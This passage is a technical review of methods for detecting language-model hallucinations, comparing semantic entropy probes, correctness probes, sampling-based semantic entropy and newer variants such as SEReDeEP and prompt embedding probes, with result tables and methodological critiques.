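The accuracy of 26% is hard to reconcile with the 64.8% that the paper lists elsewhere for the same model and dataset with short answers, and the paper does not explain the difference. The prompts may be responsible, because the template printed for this experiment lacks the five example questions used in the main experiments. If the model had no examples to follow, it may have given longer or less focused answers, which would vary more and match the answer key less often. Whatever the cause, the model started out unusually uncertain, which left a lot of room for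 the passages to reduce its entropy.

The question's topic and wording did not change in the experiment, so the probe cannot be responding only to those. But its output might fall because the prompt is long or begins with "Context:", whether or not the passage helps the model. A good control would be to add passages that do not contain the answer. The model's entropy should stay high, and so should the probe's output if it tracks entropy.

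### Detecting wrong answers

The probes are mainly meant to detect wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues compared them with correctness probes that were also linear and trained on the same number of examples. They tested both kinds first on the datasets used for training, then on datasets not used for training.

They tested the probes on new datasets in two ways. To plot performance at each layer, they trained a probe on three of the four datasets and tested it on the fourth. For the bar charts and tables, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The BioASQ result, for example, averages the scores of three probes, one trained on TriviaQA, one on SQuAD and one on NQ Open. Training on one dataset is the harder test because the probe has less variety to learn from and is more likely to pick up that dataset's peculiarities.

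The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy probes minus that of correctness probes, in points of 0.01. Negative values mean correctness probes did better. Each value is an average over the datasets, with its standard error.

| Model and answer length | Same dataset as in training | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
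| Llama-2-7B, short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | −1.9 ± 7.5 | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | −2.0 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

On familiar datasets, neither kind of probe is consistently better, and the average lead over the six rows is only 0.3 points. That is still a good result for semantic entropy probes, because they are trained without labels for which answers are correct.

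On new datasets, semantic entropy probes lead in every comparison, by 7.4 points on average. For Llama-2-7B, the advantage holds across many layers and is especially large on BioASQ. Kossen and colleagues picked the best layers for each kind of probe using results on the training datasets, so the choice of layers did not favour either kind on the new ones.

This is the strongest evidence for training on semantic entropy, but it has some limits. The table gives only differences, so a lead of ten points could mean 0.75 against 0.65, which is useful, or 0.62 against 0.52, which is much less useful. The standard errors are rough because they come from four datasets. All four contain factual questions with short answers, and three cover general knowledge. Moving from TriviaQA to NQ Open is a much smaller change than moving from quiz questions to legal advice or code. Later studies have tested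 the probes on a wider range of new datasets.

The lead is also smallest, at 2.2 points, for long answers from Llama-2-70B, and long answers are closer to how people use chatbots. Answer length alone cannot explain the small lead, because the lead is 6.2 points for long answers from the newer Llama-3-70B.

### The remaining gap to sampling

Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy probes perform slightly worse on new datasets than three methods that sample ten extra answers per question. One is semantic entropy itself, and another is naive entropy, which does not group answers by meaning. The third, p(True), shows the model its ten sampled answers and one proposed answer, asks whether the proposed answer is true or false, and measures the probability the model gives to "true".

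Semantic entropy and naive entropy use no training data, so changing the dataset does not affect them. p(True) uses a few examples in its prompt, but which dataset they came from usually made little difference. A probe, however, has to apply what it learned from one set of questions to another.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, measured the gap on seven newer models with three to eight billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They used 4,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and a set of MMLU exam questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options. Both kinds of probe read the last token of the prompt. They computed semantic entropy from 32 samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers when the training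 and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 32 samples | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 |

The semantic entropy probe's margin over chance in AUROC was about 85% of semantic entropy's on TriviaQA and 79% on MMLU. Probing the second-last token of the answer (SLT) instead of the token before generation (TBG) might have narrowed the gap a little, since SLT probes did slightly better in the 2024 experiments.

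The results give less support to the idea that the two kinds of probe are equally good on familiar questions. On TriviaQA, correctness probes did better for every model except Ministral-8B, six of the seven, though the average difference was only 1.2 points. On MMLU, they led by 5.1 points and even beat semantic entropy computed from 32 samples.

MMLU contains more questions that require reasoning, and Phillips and colleagues note that disagreement between answers is a weaker sign of error on such questions. A better semantic entropy probe would not help, because semantic entropy, its training target, is a poor guide to errors on these questions. The argument for semantic entropy therefore applies best to questions of factual recall. This comparison does not test whether the advantage holds on new datasets, because each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset.

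### Finding the neurons involved

A probe can predict semantic entropy from numbers in the hidden states that accompany the model's uncertainty but don't help produce it. *Semantic Entropy Neurons* (Han, Kossen and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2024) investigated this by finding the individual numbers, called neurons, that matter most for predicting semantic entropy, and then changing them.

To find these neurons, they trained linear probes with L1 regularisation, which replaces the squared weights of the L2 penalty with their absolute values:

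$$\sum_k |w_k|$$

Reducing a weight from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the L2 penalty by less than 0.004, so L2 does little to push small weights to zero. The same change lowers the L1 penalty by 0.05, as much as reducing a weight from 1.00 to 0.95. Training with L1 therefore sets many weights to exactly zero and keeps only those that improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty they add.

Han and colleagues found that probes using a very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as probes using all of them. When they intervened on the selected neurons while the model generated answers, the semantic uncertainty of its output changed.

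Unlike the probes alone, the intervention provides evidence that these neurons help determine how much the model's answers vary. We would expect this if semantic uncertainty is a real internal property of the model. The intervention also suggests a way to control that variation, but reducing it would not necessarily make the answers more accurate, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

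### Probes for retrieved documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model documents to read before it answers. The model can then go wrong by relying on what it learned in training instead of on the documents. ReDeEP, an earlier detector, estimates this with one score for how much the model draws on the documents and another for how much it draws on the knowledge stored in its weights. It computes these scores from similarities between hidden states and from changes in the predicted next token.

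*SEReDeEP* replaces both calculations with the outputs of semantic entropy probes. For each new token, the detector finds the 10% of document tokens that the model attends to most. The score is the number of standard deviations between the probe's output for the new token and its average output for those document tokens.

The other score concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, which is thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The detector applies the probe just before and just after this part and measures the size of the difference between the two results. A large change suggests that stored knowledge has altered the model's uncertainty. To get the final hallucination score, the detector adds up these changes over selected layers, multiplies the total by a weight, and subtracts the weighted document scores.

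*SEReDeEP* uses probes in a way that Kossen and colleagues did not test. They trained their probes to predict the semantic entropy of a complete answer from one token, whereas *SEReDeEP* applies probes to many tokens, including those in documents that the model did not write. It is not obvious how a probe's output for a document token relates to the semantic entropy of an answer, so the evidence for this use has to come from the detector's performance.

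This table compares the accuracy of the three detectors on RAGTruth and HalluRAG, two collections of answers with labelled hallucinations:

| Model and dataset | Probe alone | ReDeEP | SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, RAGTruth | 78.3% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| LLaMA3, HalluRAG | 79.9% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Mistral-7B, RAGTruth | 66.6% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B, HalluRAG | 78.7% | 84.6% | 87.0% |
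| Qwen2.5-7B, RAGTruth | 73.5% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HalluRAG | 77.7% | 83.3% | 86.0% |

The paper reports improvements of more than 3% over ReDeEP and more than 10% over a probe alone, but its own figures show smaller gains. Accuracy rose by at most 2.8 percentage points over ReDeEP and fell by 1.2 points for LLaMA3 on HalluRAG. The gain over a probe alone exceeded ten points only for Mistral-7B on RAGTruth. AUROC rose by an average of 1.2 points over ReDeEP, with almost no change for LLaMA3 on either dataset.

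The training data also came from the two test collections, and the number of layers and the weights in the final score differ for each model and dataset. The results show that semantic entropy probes can be a useful part of a larger detector tuned for a particular task, but that a probe alone does worse than ReDeEP at this one. That is understandable, since a model can contradict its documents without being uncertain.

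### Predicting the whole range of answers

A semantic entropy probe reduces the model's possible answers to one number. Phillips and colleagues introduced semantic self-distillation to keep more information. Their method trains a small neural network, called the student, to predict where the model's answers will lie in a space of meanings. Like a semantic entropy probe, it relies on the idea that hidden states contain the model's uncertainty about its answer, but it is not strictly such a probe, because the student is nonlinear and has between 600,000 and 10 million parameters.

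The training starts with 32 sampled answers per question. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together. Phillips and colleagues then compress each vector to 16 numbers. These vectors replace the grouping step and its many entailment judgements. The student receives one hidden state from the last token of the prompt and predicts up to ten clusters in the 16-dimensional space, each with a centre, a width and a share of the probability. Training adjusts the student to make the sampled answers as probable as possible under its prediction.

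To turn the predicted distribution *q* into a measure of uncertainty, they use a variant of entropy called Rényi entropy of order 2:

$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z)^2\,dz$$

The integral is large when the probability is concentrated in a small region and small when it is spread out. For separate groups of answers, the equivalent is the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities. With ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives

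$$-\ln(0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = -\ln 0.46 = 0.78 \text{ nats}$$

compared with 0.90 nats for ordinary entropy. The advantage of this variant is that a formula gives its exact value for the student's predicted clusters, without any sampling.

The student was worse than a semantic entropy probe at detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA, with an average AUROC of 0.708 against 0.759. On MMLU the two were almost equal, at 0.623 and 0.628. Compression is one likely reason for the gap on TriviaQA. When Phillips and colleagues measured the spread of the 32 sampled vectors directly, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.699 with 16 numbers per answer to 0.757 with 128. The student could not benefit from the extra detail because a larger space is harder to learn from 4,000 questions.

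The student was trained on the same samples, yet it beat the direct measurement of spread for four of the seven models on TriviaQA. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing. If all 32 answers to a question are the same, their spread is zero, whether the model is sure of the answer or repeated it by chance. The student has learned from many similar questions, so it can still rate some of these cases as riskier than others. Semantic entropy probes may benefit in the same way, since they also return a graded probability when every sample agrees.

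A predicted distribution can also be used to check a particular answer. When Phillips and colleagues paired questions with answers that the model had given to other questions, the student distinguished these mismatched pairs from matched ones with an AUROC above 0.95 for most models. This could help catch a corrupted cache that returns the wrong stored answer. The same check is much less useful for detecting factual errors, with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62, because a wrong answer is usually close in meaning to what the model was likely to produce.

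Students also kept most of their performance on a new dataset. For the three models tested, average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.04 lower for students trained on MMLU than for students trained on TriviaQA. In the reverse direction, the drop was 0.05. This fits the claim that uncertainty signals carry over to new questions. Phillips and colleagues did not run this test on correctness probes, so the results don't directly compare the two training targets.

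Their experiments also showed that making the student wider or deeper barely changed its performance. They take this as a sign that performance is limited by how much of the model's uncertainty the input, a single hidden state, contains. Joining the hidden states of the last three layers raised the average AUROC by 0.014 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.018 for Ministral-8B, but lowered it by 0.032 for Qwen3-4B, probably because the larger input led to overfitting.

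Students also varied from model to model in how closely their predictions followed the actual spread of answers, and those that followed it poorly were worse at detecting errors. Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend measuring this agreement on held-out questions before relying on a student. The same check makes sense for a semantic entropy probe, and it requires only fresh samples from the model, not an answer key.

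## The case for training probes on correct and incorrect answers

Someone who asks a language model a question wants to know whether the answer is right, and semantic entropy gives only indirect evidence of that. A correctness probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it predicts correctness directly.

One reason to train a linear probe on correctness labels is that fitting it means searching all possible weights for those that best predict correctness. With enough accurate labels, this search finds the best linear predictor of correctness that the hidden states allow, at least for questions like those in training. A semantic entropy probe on the same hidden states is one of the candidates in that search, so it can predict correctness better only if the correctness labels are scarce or unreliable, or if the questions change.

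### Predicting one's own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question. They gave each model an extra output that gives a probability at the last token of the question, which they call P(IK), for "I know". The training target is the share of the model's own answers, sampled at temperature 1, that are correct.

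This target uses repeated answers, as semantic entropy does, but it also depends on which answer is correct. Of the ten earlier replies about a minor treaty, six give 1848, three give 1849 and one gives 1852. Their semantic entropy is 0.90 nats whichever year is right. The target for P(IK) is 0.6 if the treaty dates from 1848, 0.3 if it dates from 1849 and 0 if all three years are wrong. If all ten replies give the same wrong year, both values are zero, but zero entropy suggests a safe answer, while a P(IK) target of zero means certain failure.

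P(IK) trained only on trivia questions still helped to separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems that a model could solve from those it could not. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks, however, and did not closely match how often the model succeeded. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source text or a useful hint, although the training questions had neither.

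Kadavath and colleagues recognized that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself. They compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but swapping their P(IK) training data made only a small difference. P(IK) therefore probably reflects general difficulty to a large extent. It could still help catch errors, but it is weaker evidence that a model knows what it knows.

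In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged. They fed true and false statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which tests the limits of this approach, the classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained one classifier for each of five layers of the language model, ranging from the 16th to the 32nd, which is the last. They trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, so a classifier could not succeed just by learning which training topics had more false statements.

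Kadavath and colleagues predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be correct, while Azaria and Mitchell judge finished statements that the model didn't write. Later papers call both tasks hallucination detection, although a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest correctness labels to obtain come from datasets with an answer key, which a program can compare with the model's answers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, accept an answer to a TriviaQA question if it contains the expected text. For mathematics problems, they tell the model to finish with the words "Final answer" and a number, and check the answer by its format. Rules like these can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. If the key is "Paris", the answer "Lyon, not Paris" passes. A correct solution with an unexpected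 last line may fail, and a probe trained on many such cases would partly learn to detect bad formatting.

A judging model handles differences in wording better, but it must be called for every answer and it makes mistakes. One way to reduce these mistakes is to drop doubtful cases. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) sample five answers to each TriviaQA question, have a language model grade them against the key, and keep the question only if all five are right or all five are wrong. This gives cleaner labels but removes every question with a mix of right and wrong answers.

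Long answers to open questions have no answer key, so Obeso and colleagues have Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in a response, such as names, dates and citations, and search the web for evidence about each one. Claude then labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They treat the last two as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail can get the same label as a made-up one.

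They checked these labels in two ways. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, which is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. They also inserted 904 known errors into passages based on Wikipedia and ran the labelling process on them. It caught 729 (80.6%) and missed the other 175 because it failed to pick them out as entities. It never marked an inserted error as supported. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from the unchanged text.

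False alarms at that rate can make up a much larger share of the "hallucination" labels. Suppose a set of responses contains 1,000 annotated entities, of which 200 are fabricated. The process would correctly flag those 200 and wrongly flag about 126 of the other 800, so nearly two in five "hallucination" labels would be wrong. Random mistakes mostly make a probe harder to train. Systematic mistakes are worse because the same process also labels the test data, so a probe that learned to flag obscure but true details would be scored as correct. Swapping the annotator for the stronger Claude Opus 4 changed the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01, but two models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

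Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that searching the web for every entity in thousands of long responses is expensive, but their labels are reusable. Whether a sentence is true does not depend on which model processes it, so anyone can run the same annotated text through another model and train a probe on the hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on text from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. Semantic entropy labels cannot be reused across models like this.

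### Finding errors in long answers

A long response can mix dozens of true and false claims, and readers can't tell from a single score for the whole text which ones to doubt. Jiatong Han, Neil Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, train linear probes that judge a response claim by claim. On open models with up to 405 billion parameters, the probes performed about as well as methods that sample many responses, while using up to 100 times less computation. They also worked when a smaller model processed another model's text. Kossen and Gal, who had introduced semantic entropy probes the year before, co-wrote the paper. Semantic entropy probes also save computation by avoiding repeated sampling, so the saving is not a reason to reject them.

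Obeso and colleagues score every token as the model writes it, so a system can raise an alarm mid-sentence. Their linear probe reads one layer about 95% of the way through the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

Training this probe raises a problem that single-answer probes do not have. If a model invents the phrase "born in 2002", the whole phrase gets the label "hallucinated", but only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

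$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for bad predictions that logistic regression uses. The first sum covers every token *i*, with its label *yᵢ* and the probe's prediction *pᵢ*. The weight *wᵢ* is 10 for tokens inside an annotated entity and 1 for all others, which keeps the far more numerous ordinary tokens from dominating the sum. The second sum covers each entity *s* and uses only its highest-scoring token.

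Suppose a fabricated date has three tokens and the probe scores them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the date adds 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71 to the first sum, mostly because of the two low scores. It adds only 0.11 to the second, because one high score is enough to flag the date. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the weight from the first sum to the second. The first sum provides plenty of feedback at the start, and the second later lets the probe focus on the tokens that contain the error.

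The main experiments used about 25,000 annotated responses from five models. Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version of the probe with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the language model's own layers. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of semantic entropy from ten samples. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, HealthBench contains medical questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The probes' training data included no HealthBench or MATH examples.

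| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
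| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe's lead is widest on long text, at 0.14 to 0.27. Part of this gap may come from how Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy. They cut the response off just before an entity, sample ten continuations and group them by meaning. A model could truthfully complete "She received the" with several different prizes, so the entropy would be high even though the model has the facts right. Farquhar and colleagues avoid much of this problem by writing a specific question for each claim and sampling answers to it.

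On short answers from the smaller model, the linear probe barely beats semantic entropy and scores lower than a simpler measure, the entropy of the next-token probabilities (0.938). The TriviaQA scores are also higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the test leaves out questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Phillips and colleagues, who kept such questions, measured an average of 0.771 for correctness probes on TriviaQA.

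None of these experiments includes a semantic entropy probe, but they still support training on correctness labels, because a semantic entropy probe usually does a little worse than the sampled entropy it is trained to predict. The evidence is strongest for long text, where most probes in the literature are of little use. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on LongFact, however many short examples were added to the training data.

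Even the best of these detectors misses many fabricated entities. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the LoRA probe catches 72% of fabricated ones in the larger model's LongFact responses, and the linear probe catches 65%. Obeso and colleagues also let a probe interrupt the model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and replace the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but cutting hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical.

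### The direction a correctness probe finds

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined what separates right from wrong answers inside a model. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets that come with both right and wrong answers to each prompt. For each dataset, they computed the average hidden state of the right answers, μ₀, and of the wrong answers, μ₁. The difference between them is the mean shift:

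$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The simplest detector multiplies each number in a hidden state by the matching number in δ and adds up the products. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) for right answers and (3, 3) for wrong ones. Then δ is (2, 1), the average right answer scores 4 and the average wrong answer scores 9. A new answer with the hidden state (2.5, 2) scores 7, which is closer to 9 than to 4, so it looks more like a wrong answer.

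This table gives the AUROC of several detectors, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Mean shift corrected for correlations (shrinkage LDA) | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with strong L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
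| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

Every linear probe scores answers along a single direction, given by its weights. The full probe reaches 0.952, compared with 0.834 for the mean shift, because it finds a better direction, not because it uses thousands of them.

A better direction than the mean shift exists because the numbers in a hidden state vary together for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, one number might be higher for wrong answers but also rise with sentence length, while a second reflects length alone. The second has the same average for right and wrong answers, so the mean shift gives it no weight. A good probe subtracts it from the first to cancel the effect of length. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by multiplying the mean shift, δ, by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. With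 about 4,000 numbers, that matrix has some eight million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand examples. Shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern. LDA with shrinkage closed 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the full probe, so most of the gap comes from cancelling noise and is not evidence of a complicated signal.

The drop to 0.499 would happen with any dataset, whether or not the signal was simple. Removing δ from the hidden states gives right and wrong answers the same average, so any weighted sum of the remaining numbers also has the same average for both groups. Logistic regression can then do no better than set all its weights to zero. The drop confirms that a linear probe depends on the difference in averages, but a classifier that also responds to differences in spread could still succeed.

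Lee and colleagues have other evidence that the direction is not just an artifact of the data. Answer length predicted the label with an AUROC of at most 0.610. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening the mean shift made the model less truthful on multiple-choice questions, and removing it made the model more truthful.

However, the answers came from the datasets, and the model only read them. Lee and colleagues say that this rules out a direct comparison with semantic entropy probes, which concern answers the model would produce itself. The row labelled "SEP" in one of their tables reports a last-layer probe on the paired data, so it doesn't measure how well semantic entropy works as a training target. In a small pilot, they applied the mean shift from paired TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and the mean shift of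 the generated answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A model's own errors may well have a simple direction too, but it is different from the one this study measured.

In the study, strengthening regularisation by lowering the constant *C* from 1, the default that Kossen and colleagues kept, to 0.001 raised the AUROC of last-layer probes on instruction-tuned models from 0.889 to 0.921, and of probes on the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Stronger regularisation is easy to try and might also help semantic entropy probes.

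### Near-perfect scores on ready-made answers

Some of the best scores in this field come from datasets of paired answers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, stored at four bits per weight to fit on a cheap graphics card. Linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval-QA. Methods that measure disagreement between samples did not exceed 0.541 on any dataset.

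Aiersilan points out that this contrast follows from the design of the test, in which each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A method that samples its own answers to the question doesn't use the supplied answer, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Semantic entropy would fail in the same way, as would any probe on the last token before generation, including a correctness probe.

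The HaluEval-QA scores probably depend partly on how the dataset was built. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, while the right ones are reference answers from HotpotQA, an older question-answering dataset, so the two kinds may differ in style or length for reasons unrelated to truth. One of Aiersilan's measurements supports this. Attention weights determine how much one token draws on each earlier token, and their entropy is high when they are spread evenly. In the model's first layer, the attention entropy of the last answer token alone separated right from wrong HaluEval-QA answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The first layer comes so early in the model's processing that this separation is unlikely to come from factual knowledge.

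Each question comes with a passage of evidence, and Aiersilan's explanation for the result is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Even if that is right, a probe could score well by detecting whether an answer repeats words from the passage. A classifier given only an answer's length and its overlap with the passage would show how well a probe could score from such cues alone. Each score is also based on only 80 held-out answers, a fifth of the 400 items, and Aiersilan reports the layer that scored best on those same answers.

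*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes on hallucinations that people had created by editing correct text, and found that the probes transferred poorly to hallucinations that a model had produced itself. The pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests the same. For monitoring a model's own answers, a score of 0.85 on text that the model wrote is better evidence than 0.998 on HaluEval-QA.

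### Whether larger classifiers help

If the hidden states for true and false answers differ mainly in their average, a neural network should classify them little better than a linear probe does. Results on paired answers fit this prediction. When Lee and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a network of 256 units, AUROC changed by at most 0.002 in each of nine combinations. In all twelve of Aiersilan's tests, the two kinds of classifier scored within 0.01 of each other.

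In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for long text. They used Qwen2.5-7B and the annotated responses that Obeso and colleagues released, along with an enlarged version of LongFact.

| Test set | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| LongFact, enlarged | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 |
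| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 |

The network's AUROC is 0.05 to 0.09 higher than the linear probe's on three of the four datasets. But Liang and Wang also designed a new loss function for the network, with a component that puts more weight on tokens that are hard to classify. Removing that component lowered the network's AUROC by 0.37, far more than the difference between the two classifiers. They do not report training a linear probe with the same loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the network.

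They also evaluate single tokens, whereas Obeso and colleagues evaluate whole entities. This compares a fabricated date with ordinary words as well as with true dates, so a classifier can score higher by recognising which tokens belong to names and dates. A network may be better at that without being better at detecting falsehood. Lee and colleagues see no contradiction between the results, because reading one token of a supplied answer is a different task from scoring every token of a generated one. A linear probe is still the sensible default for a single answer. For long text, a small network is worth testing against a linear probe with the same loss and strong regularisation.

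### Adapting the model to the detector

Changing the hidden states themselves has produced more consistent gains. The LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues do this, and they beat linear probes in every row of the results above, by 0.01 to 0.05. But the added matrices also change what the model writes, which Obeso and colleagues limit by penalizing any change in the next-token probabilities. At a medium setting, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on LongFact was 0.890, against 0.854 for the linear probe, and a judging model rated the altered model's answers about as good as the original's.

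Mrykhin and Malykh change the input instead of the model's weights. Their method, Prompt Embedding Probes, inserts a few extra vectors that correspond to no word among the vectors for the input tokens, usually at the beginning. Training adjusts these extra vectors together with the weights of a linear probe, so that the hidden state the probe reads becomes more useful for predicting errors. Five extra vectors with 4,096 numbers each give 20,480 trainable numbers in addition to the probe's weights.

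They tested the method on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The models wrote the answers themselves. In each cell, the first number is the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe and the second is that of a Prompt Embedding Probe:

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
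| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

The improvement is statistically reliable in every case except the smallest model on MedQA, where neither probe does much better than guessing. In eight of the nine cases, a Prompt Embedding Probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers even beats a linear probe that reads it afterwards.

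Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fit their linear probes with *C* = 1, and Lee and colleagues gained 0.02 to 0.03 by regularising more strongly. A difference that size could explain most of the smallest improvements, but not the gains of about 0.1 on TriviaQA with the two larger models.

The method also loses much of the efficiency that makes probes attractive. Fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states takes little computation, whereas every training step for the inserted vectors has to pass through the whole language model. Training took about 85 minutes on an Nvidia H200 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. Vectors at the beginning of the text also affect every hidden state after them, so a service has to run the text through the model a second time to keep its answers unchanged. The gains also depend on the questions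 being similar to those used in training. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, the method scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

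## The case for estimating uncertainty without the model's hidden states

Many of the most capable models run on services that return only text, sometimes with log-probabilities. Detectors that use only these outputs work on any model that provides them, and some need no training. If a company replaces its model, every probe must be retrained on new labels, while sampled semantic entropy works on the new model immediately. Sampled semantic entropy also isn't trained on a set of questions, so a new topic can't fall outside its training data.

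Sampling is also usually slightly more accurate than a semantic entropy probe, which is trained to approximate it, so anyone who has the compute to generate the ten answers has little reason to use the probe.

### What sampling achieved in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and dataset. The six models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in one sentence, and each method tried to predict which answers were wrong:

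| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| p(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Correctness probe | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy and naive entropy use the same sampled answers, so the 0.10 gap between their scores comes from grouping the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy's scores varied little between model families and sizes, from 0.78 to 0.81. The discrete version, which needs only text, performed about as well.

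The correctness probe in this comparison was weak. It read only the final hidden state and was trained on 400 examples, a fifth as many as Kossen and colleagues later used for short answers. In the newer tests by Phillips and colleagues, correctness probes did nearly as well as sampled semantic entropy on TriviaQA and better on MMLU. The table is therefore stronger evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps than that sampling beats probing.

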